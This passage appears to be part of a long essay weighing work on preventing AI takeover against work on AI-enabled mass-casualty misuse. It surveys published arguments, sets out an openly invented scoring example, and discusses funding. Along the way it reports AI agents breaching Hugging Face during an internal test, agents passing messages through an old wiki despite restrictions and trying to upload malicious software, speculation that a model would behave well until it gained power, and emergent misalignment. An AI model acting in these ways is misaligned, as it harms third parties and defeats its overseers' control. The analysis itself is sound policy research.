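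Testing carries over when it measures what a model can do. According to a paper summary on MIRI's *Research* page, evaluations can establish that a model has at least a certain level of ability and can assess some misuse risks if the testers try hard enough. Barnett and Scher also want tests of ability to help decide when to use the off switch. But MIRI argues that no test of behaviour will show whether a capable model would seize power if it could. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists loss-of-control assessment beside system evaluations and secure facilities for running them, so researchers are at least planning the two kinds of work together, though this doesn't show that a team good at one will be good at the other.

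Whether a legal duty helps prevent takeover depends on when it applies. A duty to vet customers or filter answers begins when a company offers a model to the public. Stein-Perlman particularly fears that a misaligned model will hack the data centre and gain power there while its developer is still using it internally. Rules about customers would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaching Hugging Face during an internal test. A law that let officials halt training or internal use would serve both aims. Voluntary policies are weaker. In 2025, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allowed lower safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them.

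People who put takeover first can also argue that preventing it would help prevent misuse. Barnett and Scher point out that the ability to monitor and stop AI projects would also help against terrorism, so a government that built it to prevent takeover, the harder problem, would get much of the protection against misuse too. But they call winning over decision-makers the hardest part of building an off switch, and fear of misuse is one of the concerns they suggest raising with them. An official who has spent years on bioweapons may be easier to persuade than one who has never thought about AI.

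Companies are the most plausible place for work on misuse to displace work on preventing AI takeover. A researcher there might spend a year making a biology filter slightly harder to fool instead of studying whether a model hides its goals, but a misaligned model that never asked about biology would not encounter the filter.

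## The view that mass casualties should set the priorities

Other people would reverse that order, working first on the disasters that people might cause with AI's help and treating takeover as a distant worry or a fiction. Critics of the AI safety field often conflate two arguments that lead towards this position. The first, about values, is that a small group with unusual moral beliefs has decided which disasters matter most. The second, about evidence, is that takeover is too speculative to guide policy. A person can accept either argument and reject the other, and the two can support opposite policies on AI.

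### Who decides which disasters count

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which they trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They identify three beliefs behind it. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in humans becoming something beyond present humans. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should aim for the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermism is the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future.

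These beliefs affect which disasters count as existential catastrophes. Bostrom's definition includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. A billion years of fair, sustainable life without major new technology would therefore be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree. Even among philosophers, only 23.6% identified with consequentialism in a survey they cite, and total utilitarians are a fraction of those.

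Disasters from which humanity recovers barely register on this approach. Bostrom called the great catastrophes of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In one of his examples, there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will come to exist. Reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth, on average:

10⁵⁴ × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives

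Saving a billion people alive now looks trivial beside that. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody knows such probabilities well enough to multiply them, or knows which catastrophes would change humanity's long-run course. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions might leave the survivors much more exposed to the next one. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how each hazard adds to the overall danger, without first sorting hazards into existential and merely catastrophic.

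They also fear what governments might do in the name of preventing extinction. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. Bostrom has discussed fitting everyone with a tag carrying cameras and microphones, in case some future technology makes it easy to destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to debate such proposals and the wider public to decide whether to approve them.

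Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. They also think people with many different moral theories have strong reasons to worry about extinction, so their argument doesn't remove AI takeover from the list of priorities, and may even favour stronger action against it. They complain that Ord, in *The Precipice*, names AI as the largest risk but recommends research on aligned AI rather than delaying or stopping development. On that point they are closer to MIRI than to most of its critics.

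Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) apply a similar criticism to AI in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written on behalf of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable present a political choice as a fixed fact. Expert forecasts of superintelligence are, in their view, personal judgements about something unprecedented, and aren't based on observed frequencies as forecasts of coin flips can be. They also argue that calculations about extinction leave out rights and dignity, which can't be added up in the same way, so preventing extinction is a less neutral priority than it looks from the near-universal agreement that extinction would be bad.

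The objection from Loi and colleagues is strongest against anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous future population. It is much weaker against Shulman and Thornley, whose cost-benefit case gave future generations no weight, or against MIRI, whose 90% forecast would be an emergency for people alive today. Loi and colleagues don't make mass casualties the top priority either. The work they describe deals with election misinformation, discrimination by algorithms and the conditions of workers who train AI. A funder persuaded by them might move money away from preventing AI takeover without giving any of it to pandemic defence.

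### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Loi and colleagues say that imagined catastrophes draw attention and resources away from present harms. Others have said so too. *Big bang, low bar* quotes *Nature* as telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Researchers can test the part about attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people:

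| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February | 3,000 in the US |
| 2 | May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | June | 4,800 in the US |

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real news in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

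The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest study. Across all the groups in that study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and about equally serious if they happened.

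This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, but some people have concluded too much from it. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as showing that the claim is false. Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, but not how foundations award grants or how ministers spend their time, which is where Loi and colleagues see much of the damage. The immediate harms studied were also ones like bias, misinformation and job losses, so we can't infer much from the result about whether fear of takeover crowds out fear of an engineered pandemic.

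Extinction stories may also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, a campaigner worried about AI takeover might win more support by talking about those subjects instead.

### Takeover as a speculative risk

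Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument from evidence in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's view of future generations.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a risk "speculative" if it may turn out to be zero and more research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. A forecast of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, and measurements are unlikely to remove it. Kapoor and Narayanan consider AI takeover speculative, like the asteroid impact. They want more research on it but would not base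 policy on it yet.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the risk could be zero because organisations give machines responsibility gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. MIRI replies that a more capable system would behave well until it had real power. Kapoor and Narayanan call such deception an engineering problem. They say developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on outside controls if both fail. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

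Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, makes a blunter version of the argument. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk after the Hugging Face breach, he called AI extinction a "made-up risk", about as worrying as aliens landing tomorrow, and named biological warfare and possibly nuclear war as real risks. That comes close to ranking mass casualties first. Kapoor and Narayanan rank the risks differently. They think that if AI is normal technology, inequality, job losses and damage to democracy become far more important than any of the catastrophes. But they do have a definite plan for the catastrophes that people might cause.

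### Resilience against nonproliferation

They propose resilience, meaning defences that limit harm no matter who causes it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to restrict powerful AI to a few actors through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models.

Phishing, in which an attacker sends a fake email to steal someone's password, shows why they prefer resilience. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or for fraud, so training a model to refuse will either block honest users or miss the criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against a phishing email whether or not AI wrote it. The corresponding defences against biological weapons are controls on the materials and equipment an attacker would need.

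Kapoor and Narayanan go further and argue that nonproliferation could make the risks they consider real worse, in several ways:

- **Shared weaknesses.** If most software relies on a few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it everywhere. Computer worms spread in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.
- **Weaker defenders.** Software companies use AI to find flaws in their own code before attackers do. Restrictions take this tool from people who obey the rules, while determined attackers train their own.
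- **Fewer safety researchers.** If only a few companies can build the best models, only their staff can study those models closely.
- **A single barrier.** A theft of weights, or a discovery that makes training much cheaper, would put dangerous abilities into many hands at once. A country that had relied on keeping them scarce would have neglected its other defences.
- **More powerful systems.** A developer that wants a model to judge its users' intentions may give it access to their private data and more freedom to decide. That gives a misaligned system more to work with.

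They also raise a political objection in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI, and estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that still insisted on nonproliferation would need ever stricter controls, perhaps including control over which research people may publish.

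If these arguments are right, the two aims conflict. People who fear a takeover want few developers, because governments can monitor a small number, but people who fear terrorists, or abuse of power by those few developers, have a reason to want AI spread widely. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a compromise would work.

The conflict is narrower than this suggests, though. They sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three to help however AI develops: protecting democratic institutions, building expertise, and direct defences such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Much of this reappears in their joint essay with the *AI 2027* authors. Only the fourth group, which includes promoting competition, encouraging open models and dividing authority among several regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. By 2026 they had also described chip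 export controls as a modest intervention and said that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the comparison of AI with earlier technologies but suggests that the policy conclusions drawn from it may still be right, because it is even more important not to slow down defenders if AI is abnormal.

### What resilience might not withstand

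The obvious difficulty is a superintelligent adversary. In the argument that Loi and colleagues summarise and oppose, such a system would be too fast and sophisticated for anyone to beat, so people must prevent it rather than wait to react. Most of the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend were developed against human attackers, and a system more capable than every defender could look for gaps between those defences. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that defenders would have powerful AI too, but that helps only if the defenders' AI does what they intend. The plan may therefore still need alignment, at least for the systems used for defence.

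Resilience can also be too slow against human attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers briefly had the upper hand when the internet was new, and that 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Businesses lost money until defences caught up, but if defences against pathogens were similarly delayed, many thousands of people could die. That alone might justify temporarily limiting access to advanced AI, which Kapoor and Narayanan accept could help in the short run.

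Building these defences requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government is bad at all of this, though they want governments to improve. Restricting a company takes only a decision by the executive branch. A funder choosing today therefore has to compare restrictions that a government might impose with defences that it might never build.

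Another reply is that preventing an AI takeover could come first even if only deaths count. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an engineered virus kills a million people in the next decade, or 100,000 expected deaths. If a takeover would kill all eight billion people, a one-in-80,000 chance of takeover would mean the same number of expected deaths. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected deaths would be eight million, and someone who cared only about casualties would put takeover first unless it were far harder to prevent.

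Kapoor and Narayanan would refuse to do this calculation. They say there are no similar past events or precise models from which to estimate the chance of takeover, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. That is a fair objection to an estimate of one in a thousand, but it applies equally to one in a million, and spending nothing on takeover amounts to assuming the lower figure.

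They offer a different test for policy under uncertainty, which is whether a measure would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind it proved wrong. Encouraging open models seems to fail this test, since they themselves say it might release a superintelligence that nobody can control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, but model weights can't be recalled once they are released.

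### The incidents of summer 2026

The breach of Hugging Face supports one of these arguments and weakens another. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic against the intruders and had to use Chinese ones. Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI* also reports that the company turned to a Chinese open model, before it knew that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack. The attackers were running on the best American models while the defender could not use them, which is almost exactly the harm that Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted from restrictions. More than 40 companies and other organisations, led by Nvidia, have since formed an alliance to share open security tools.

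But the attack came from an internal test, not from a product that customers were using. In their 2025 guide, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which is why they worried less about the speed of development. An attack on another company during an evaluation is hard to reconcile with that view. It is consistent with their advice to harden the targets, since better security at Hugging Face would have helped against any attacker.

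Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded on 14 September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. At more than 13,000 words, it is their longest treatment of safety since the original essay. They call these events loss-of-control incidents without hedging, and mention others, including agents that used an old wiki to pass messages despite restrictions and agents that tried to upload malicious software to a public repository. They say the AI safety community has largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment, and present their view as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

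## How the choice of aim changes a ranking

Two people who agree on how likely every disaster is and how much each safety measure would help can still rank the measures differently, because there is more than one reasonable way to score a risk to life.

Engineers often draw a curve showing, for every number of deaths n, the chance that an accident kills more than n people. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online textbook, builds one from two possible accidents. One has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 10 people, and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100. The yearly chance of more than 5 deaths is therefore 1.1%, nearly all of it from the smaller accident, while the chance of more than 50 deaths is 0.1%, all of it from the larger one. Expected deaths, the sum of each death toll multiplied by its probability, are 0.2 a year, half from each accident.

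If preventing either accident cost the same, someone who wanted fewer accidents would prevent the smaller one. Someone who wanted to minimize expected deaths would have no preference, and someone who cared only about death tolls above 50 would ignore the smaller one.

### Three scores

Let N be the number of people who die in AI disasters over some period, such as the next ten years. Each score below compares the world without a safety measure (marked 0) to the world with it (marked 1).

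- **Threshold score:** P₀(N > n) − P₁(N > n), the cut in the chance that more than n people die.
- **Expected-deaths score:** E₀(N) − E₁(N), the cut in expected deaths.
- **Extinction score:** P₀(extinction) − P₁(extinction), the cut in the chance that everyone dies.

The threshold score suits the mass-casualty aim when people state that aim as a number of deaths, as some AI laws do. It counts all disasters above the threshold equally, so if n is 1,000, an attack that kills 1,001 people counts the same as one that kills everybody.

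The extinction score has an equally abrupt cutoff at the other end of the scale, since preventing a disaster that would kill seven billion people and leave a billion survivors would score zero. The score also leaves out permanent losses in which people survive, although the extinction aim includes them. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even people who care overwhelmingly about the far future shouldn't focus only on existential risk, because many other interventions have expected value comparable to that of reducing it.

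A high enough casualty threshold makes the threshold score behave like the extinction score. For example, few disasters short of extinction would cross the 5-billion threshold that Shulman and Thornley use.

Regulators don't have to choose one point on the curve. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observe that regulators who limit deaths in other industries seem to set several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than a single one. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives a general formula for such a limit:

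P(N > n) ≤ C/nᵅ

C sets how strict the limit is overall. If α is 1, a disaster that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. If α is 2, it must be a hundred times less likely. A government that chose α = 2 would give large disasters more weight than expected deaths alone would justify, but would still pay attention to small ones.

### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented, including the effects of the five kinds of work. Suppose a takeover causes extinction half the time and otherwise kills nobody. With 8 billion people alive, that makes 4 billion expected deaths per takeover. Suppose also that a misuse catastrophe causes extinction 0.1% of the time and kills 10 million people on average, with 8 million of that average coming from the rare extinctions.

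Let m be the amount by which a measure cuts the chance of a misuse catastrophe, and t the amount by which it cuts the chance of takeover. Suppose also that every misuse catastrophe and every takeover counts as crossing the casualty threshold. Then:

- threshold score = m + t
- expected-deaths score = (10 million × m) + (4 billion × t)
- extinction score = (0.001 × m) + (0.5 × t)

Adding the chances of each disaster slightly overstates the chance of at least one, because more than one could happen. Shulman and Thornley avoided this by multiplying the chances that each disaster does not happen and subtracting the result from 100%, so their total for the century was 17% rather than 18%. The example uses addition on the assumption that both disasters are rare enough for the error to be small.

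In this table, the cuts and the threshold and extinction scores are in percentage points.

| Measure | Cut in misuse catastrophe | Cut in takeover | Threshold score | Expected deaths prevented | Extinction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity safeguards | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 2.1 million | 0.026 |
| Weight security | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 12.1 million | 0.151 |
| Compute governance | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 16.0 million | 0.200 |
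| Alignment research | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 20.0 million | 0.250 |
| Release restrictions | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 4.0 million | 0.050 |

The threshold score ranks biosecurity first and alignment fourth. The extinction score ranks alignment first and biosecurity last, and ranking by expected deaths gives the same order.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 when they are identical to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The formula uses the squared difference between each measure's two ranks. Here the squares add up to 28, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 28)/(5 × 24) = −0.4. Biosecurity and alignment account for 25 of the 28, and the other three measures each move by one place.

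The expected-deaths and extinction scores agree because they give takeover nearly the same value relative to misuse catastrophe. A percentage point of takeover risk counts 400 times as much as a percentage point of misuse-catastrophe risk in the expected-deaths score, 500 times as much in the extinction score, and the same in the threshold score. Biosecurity leads when this ratio is below 1.6, weight security leads between 1.6 and 2.5, and alignment leads above 2.5. Compute governance never leads, although it comes second on two of the scores.

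A funder who wants to serve both aims has to decide how much progress on one is worth in terms of the other. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide for people choosing what to work on, explicitly treats a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction as equivalent to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. It calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain.

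Alignment ranks fourth only if the threshold score includes takeovers in which nobody dies. If the score counts only deaths, half the takeovers are excluded. Alignment then scores 0.35 and comes last, while compute governance and release restrictions tie for third at 0.5. The extinction ranking stays the same even if every takeover counts as a permanent loss of humanity's future, which makes each percentage point of takeover risk count as much as 1,000 points of misuse catastrophe risk.

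### How unlikely takeover would have to be

Someone who thinks takeover is much less likely than the example assumes should expect every measure to prevent less of it. Multiply all the takeover effects by a factor s, so that the expected-deaths score becomes:

(10 million × m) + (4 billion × s × t)

Biosecurity cuts the chance of a misuse catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points more than weight security does, which saves 40,000 more lives on average. Weight security cuts the chance of takeover by 0.25 percentage points more than biosecurity does, which saves 10 million × s more lives. The two advantages are equal when s is 0.004. For weight security and alignment, the corresponding figures are 50,000 lives and 8 million × s lives, which are equal when s is 0.00625.

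| Value of s | Measure that prevents most expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Below 0.004 | Biosecurity safeguards |
| 0.004 to 0.00625 | Weight security |
| Above 0.00625 | Alignment research |

So a sceptic who counts expected deaths would rank biosecurity first only if they thought takeover was less than 1/250 as likely as the example assumes. If the example assumed a 10% chance of takeover, the sceptic's estimate would have to be below 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. A sceptic as firm as Kaplan would presumably go lower still.

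The switching points depend on whether the figure of 10 million deaths already includes the rare extinctions. If 10 million is the toll of an ordinary misuse catastrophe alone, adding the extinctions raises the average to about 18 million and the two switching points to about 0.007 and 0.011.

The ranking by extinction score also changes with s. Biosecurity leads when s is below 0.0032, and alignment leads when s is above 0.005. A funder who cares only about extinction but thinks takeover is unlikely enough should start with biosecurity, because misuse would then be the more preventable route to extinction.

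In this example, the ranking depends on how likely takeover is and on whether the funder uses a threshold or counts expected deaths. The choice between expected deaths and extinction changes which measure ranks first only for some values of s between 0.0032 and 0.00625. Parfit's argument about future generations might persuade a funder to spend far more in total without changing which measure they fund first.

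A real funder would have to estimate all ten cuts in the table. Koessler and colleagues see a benefit in estimating risk, because a company that measures the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units can avoid tolerating much more danger from one than from the other. But they think estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so they advise companies to let them inform decisions without determining them, and to rely mainly on tests of what a model can do.

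### Cost

The scores say how much a measure would achieve but not what it would cost. 80,000 Hours breaks the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Solvability is how much of the problem would be solved by doubling the effort that goes into it. Neglectedness is higher when less money goes to the problem, because an extra dollar is then a bigger proportional increase.

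Differences in cost could reverse either ranking in the example, but would reverse the threshold ranking more easily. Alignment's extinction score is nearly ten times biosecurity's, so biosecurity is better value on that score only if it costs about a tenth as much or less. Biosecurity's threshold score is 1.75 times alignment's, so alignment is better value on that score if it costs less than 57% as much.

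In the budget that Shulman and Thornley proposed, pandemic defences cost about 30 times as much as AI safety. At those prices, alignment would be better value even on the threshold score, but the effects in the example are invented, so this result isn't evidence about real budgets. Their pandemic total also combines very different measures. One is a network to look for new pathogens in American water, which would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. Another is raising the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention to $80 million a year, less than a hundredth of the network's running cost. If the convention did a fiftieth as much good as the network, it would be better value.

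It is easy to bias a comparison by defining one problem more narrowly than the other. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow, well-chosen problems tend to look better than broad ones, as fighting malaria does beside global health in general. Comparing the best single biosecurity measure with all of alignment research would unfairly favor biosecurity for the same reason.

### Neglect

Neglect matters because funders tend to take the best opportunities first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that in areas with many separate problems, benefits grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. Each doubling of the money then buys about the same amount of progress, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already invested. His example is new drugs in the United States, where approvals have accumulated at a roughly steady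 rate although spending has grown exponentially.

If alignment and compute governance had equal budgets, alignment would lead by about 25% on the extinction score, and a 25% rise in its funding would make the next dollar equally useful in either. Funding can change faster than that. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers, reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, granted $400 million in 2025 and expects it to grant $1 billion in 2026, though the digest's figures are often best guesses. If the whole field grew at that rate, an extra dollar would do only 40% as much good as a year earlier. These grants cover AI safety in general, so they don't show how much alignment research alone has grown.

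A funder could call biosecurity crowded or almost empty, depending on which work is counted. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a rough estimate from early 2024, put worldwide spending at about $130 billion a year on a loose definition that includes most work on disease outbreaks. Philanthropy supplied about $1 billion, and about 4% of the philanthropic money, or $40 million, went to priorities for preventing the very worst biological disasters.

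80,000 Hours suggests counting only direct effort, meaning money people spend with the problem in mind, and then lowering the problem's solvability score if other work is already helping. For example, much vaccine research would help against an engineered pandemic, even though the researchers were thinking of natural ones. By this method, the $40 million is a fair measure of direct effort, but a funder who uses it can't assume that nobody else has tried the obvious ideas.

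### Solvability

Doubts about a single measure can change the ranking more than doubts about takeover. Alignment still ranks first on expected deaths if all five takeover effects are divided by 100, but it falls to last if only its own effect is divided by 100. Cutting that effect from 0.5 to 0.39 points would be enough to put it behind compute governance.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that one problem can be 100 times as tractable as another, but rarely is. Suppose that doubling the money for an ordinary problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. If returns are logarithmic, a problem ten times harder needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the money, for the same chance. The post argues that most solvable problems are easier than that.

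### Dividing a budget

Diminishing returns also make it unwise to spend everything on the top-ranked measure. Suppose that one funder controls all the money and that each doubling of a measure's budget achieves the cut given in the example. The best budget then gives each measure a share proportional to its score.

| Measure | Share under the threshold score | Share under the extinction score |
|---|---|---|
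| Biosecurity safeguards | 28% | 4% |
| Weight security | 24% | 22% |
| Compute governance | 18% | 30% |
| Alignment research | 16% | 37% |
| Release restrictions | 14% | 7% |

The two budgets give weight security nearly the same share and differ most on biosecurity. The threshold budget is also much more even, with no measure getting more than twice the share of any other. A small foundation would have to start from what others already spend. If companies were already paying for plenty of alignment research, for example, a foundation that cared only about extinction might do best to put all its money into compute governance.

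The logarithmic rule is rough, although *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* notes that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote that it uses the rule by default. Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to understate returns when a field is very new and overstate them when a field is nearly finished. *Against neglectedness* objects that the whole approach fails where work does little good until someone combines it all at the end. MIRI views alignment in a similar way, since a superintelligence with almost the right goals might be as deadly as one with the wrong goals. On that view, a funder who gave alignment 16% of the budget might achieve almost nothing, and should either spend enough to finish the work or put the money elsewhere.

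## Whether alignment research reduces misuse or makes it easier

In the invented example, alignment research slightly reduced the chance of a misuse catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give reasons to think it might raise that chance instead. They argue that an extremely capable system might take over if misaligned, but an aligned one would give whoever directed it more power than anyone could safely hold.

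Some people think catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, and in many cases perhaps impossible, if nobody had done any alignment work. Someone who wants to use AI to set up a dictatorship needs a system that will reliably carry out a long plan, and a system with other goals won't.

### Whose goals the system serves

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment, since a completely aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system could serve people other than its operators. The people in danger are those whose goals the system leaves out, so the danger depends on who they are.

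An AI system that does whatever its user asks will help someone who wants to poison people as readily as it helps a nurse. Companies have an incentive to favor such systems because people pay more for a product that does what they ask.

A model that serves its developer will refuse to help poisoners if the developer doesn't want to help them. The danger then comes from the developer, or from a government that can coerce the developer's staff. Some current models refuse harmful requests even from the people who built them, but those people can retrain the models whenever they like. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this situation very unstable, because everyone else has to rely on the goodwill of a few people or on somebody keeping those people under tight control.

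A system could also serve everyone whose interests matter morally. Friederich's argument would then fail because nobody would be left out. This is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the problem a tradeoff that depends on circumstances, not a proven dilemma. But anyone who can retrain the system can change whose goals it serves, so designing it to serve everyone protects people only while nobody hostile can retrain it.

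Alignment can be "static", meaning that a system matches the goals people have now, or "dynamic", meaning that it keeps up as those goals change. Dynamic alignment protects better against AI takeover but permits longer and more elaborate misuse. A static system might stop serving a would-be dictator whose goals changed partway through a plan, but it would then be pursuing goals that nobody holds any more.

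A partially aligned AI system might be aligned enough not to take over but too unreliable to use in a catastrophic plot. Or it might be obedient enough to carry out one devastating attack and still be liable to take over later.

### What each technique offers a bad actor

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, a language model gives the feedback by judging answers against written principles. Both methods are usually meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make the model more useful to a poisoner, and harmlessness is supposed to compensate for that. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, the inventors of constitutional AI acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

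Developers can also edit a model's internal representations. They find the pattern of activity that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen it as the model runs. Weakening the pattern makes the model less honest.

Robustness researchers try to keep a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile. Their work doesn't give the model new goals, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no comparably direct path from it to misuse.

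| Technique | What a bad actor could gain | Access needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | A more helpful model | Ordinary use | Any user |
| Human feedback | A model retrained for harmful goals | Further training | Designers, thieves, and users if the company offers it |
| Constitutional AI | The same retraining with less human labour | Further training | Designers, thieves, and users if the company offers it |
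| Editing representations | Direct control over a model's traits | The model's internal activity | Designers, thieves, and anyone if the weights are open |
| Robustness | Nothing directly, though it could make bad goals harder to change | Further training | Mainly designers |

### Refusal and robustness as replies

Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it harder for terrorists to misuse, and a model that has learned to avoid causing harm may also be less likely to cause it on its own initiative. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that harmlessness training helps prevent misuse but doubt that it is reliable. Users keep finding ways around refusals, even without retraining the model.

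Refusals that users can sometimes get around are still better than none. The argument that alignment makes misuse easier relies on comparing an aligned system with a completely unaligned one, which a company could hardly sell. Companies will train models to be helpful whatever a foundation does, so the foundation should ask what its own grant would add. That varies a lot between projects. For example, a cheaper way to make a model obey any instruction could help a terrorist, but a test for whether a model hides its goals probably wouldn't.

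A very capable system might protect itself by resisting misuse. But many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them, and this also lets people repurpose them.

Robustness has the opposite problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider it a good candidate for reducing the tradeoff, but note that a perfectly robust system would be impossible to redirect if its goals were bad to begin with. Something similar may already happen in consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a plain request the same way it responds to one wrapped in text meant to sway it. The method can help against jailbreaks, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites evidence from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) that it can also reinforce bad tendencies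 a model already has. Robustness therefore serves both aims best when developers can check the model's goals first.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still think alignment research may be worth doing, even if it always makes misuse somewhat easier. They want alignment papers to include a short assessment of how bad actors could use the method, and they want safety tests to consider misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by users. They also suggest giving more weight to governance, because measures such as outside risk assessments and slowing the race between companies seldom reduce the danger of misalignment by increasing the danger of misuse, or the reverse.

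### The effect on the two rankings

If alignment research in the earlier example raised the chance of a misuse catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points instead of lowering it by that much, its threshold score would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, taking it from fourth place to last. It would still prevent the most expected deaths. Compute governance would overtake it on that measure only if alignment research made a misuse catastrophe about 40 percentage points more likely, because each point of takeover risk adds 400 times as many expected deaths as a point of misuse risk.

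But those figures leave out permanent subjugation by a few people in charge of an aligned system, which falls under the aim of preventing extinction however few people die. If such a seizure of power counts as heavily as an AI takeover, alignment research would have no net benefit for that aim if it made a seizure more likely by as much as it made a takeover less likely. A funder with that aim should worry most about the system's designers and governments, while one trying to prevent mass casualties has more reason to worry about users and people who steal the system.

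### Emergent misalignment

Experiments since 2025 have raised the possibility that misuse and misalignment, treated here so far as separate problems, have a common cause inside the model.

Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including calls to wipe out humanity. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

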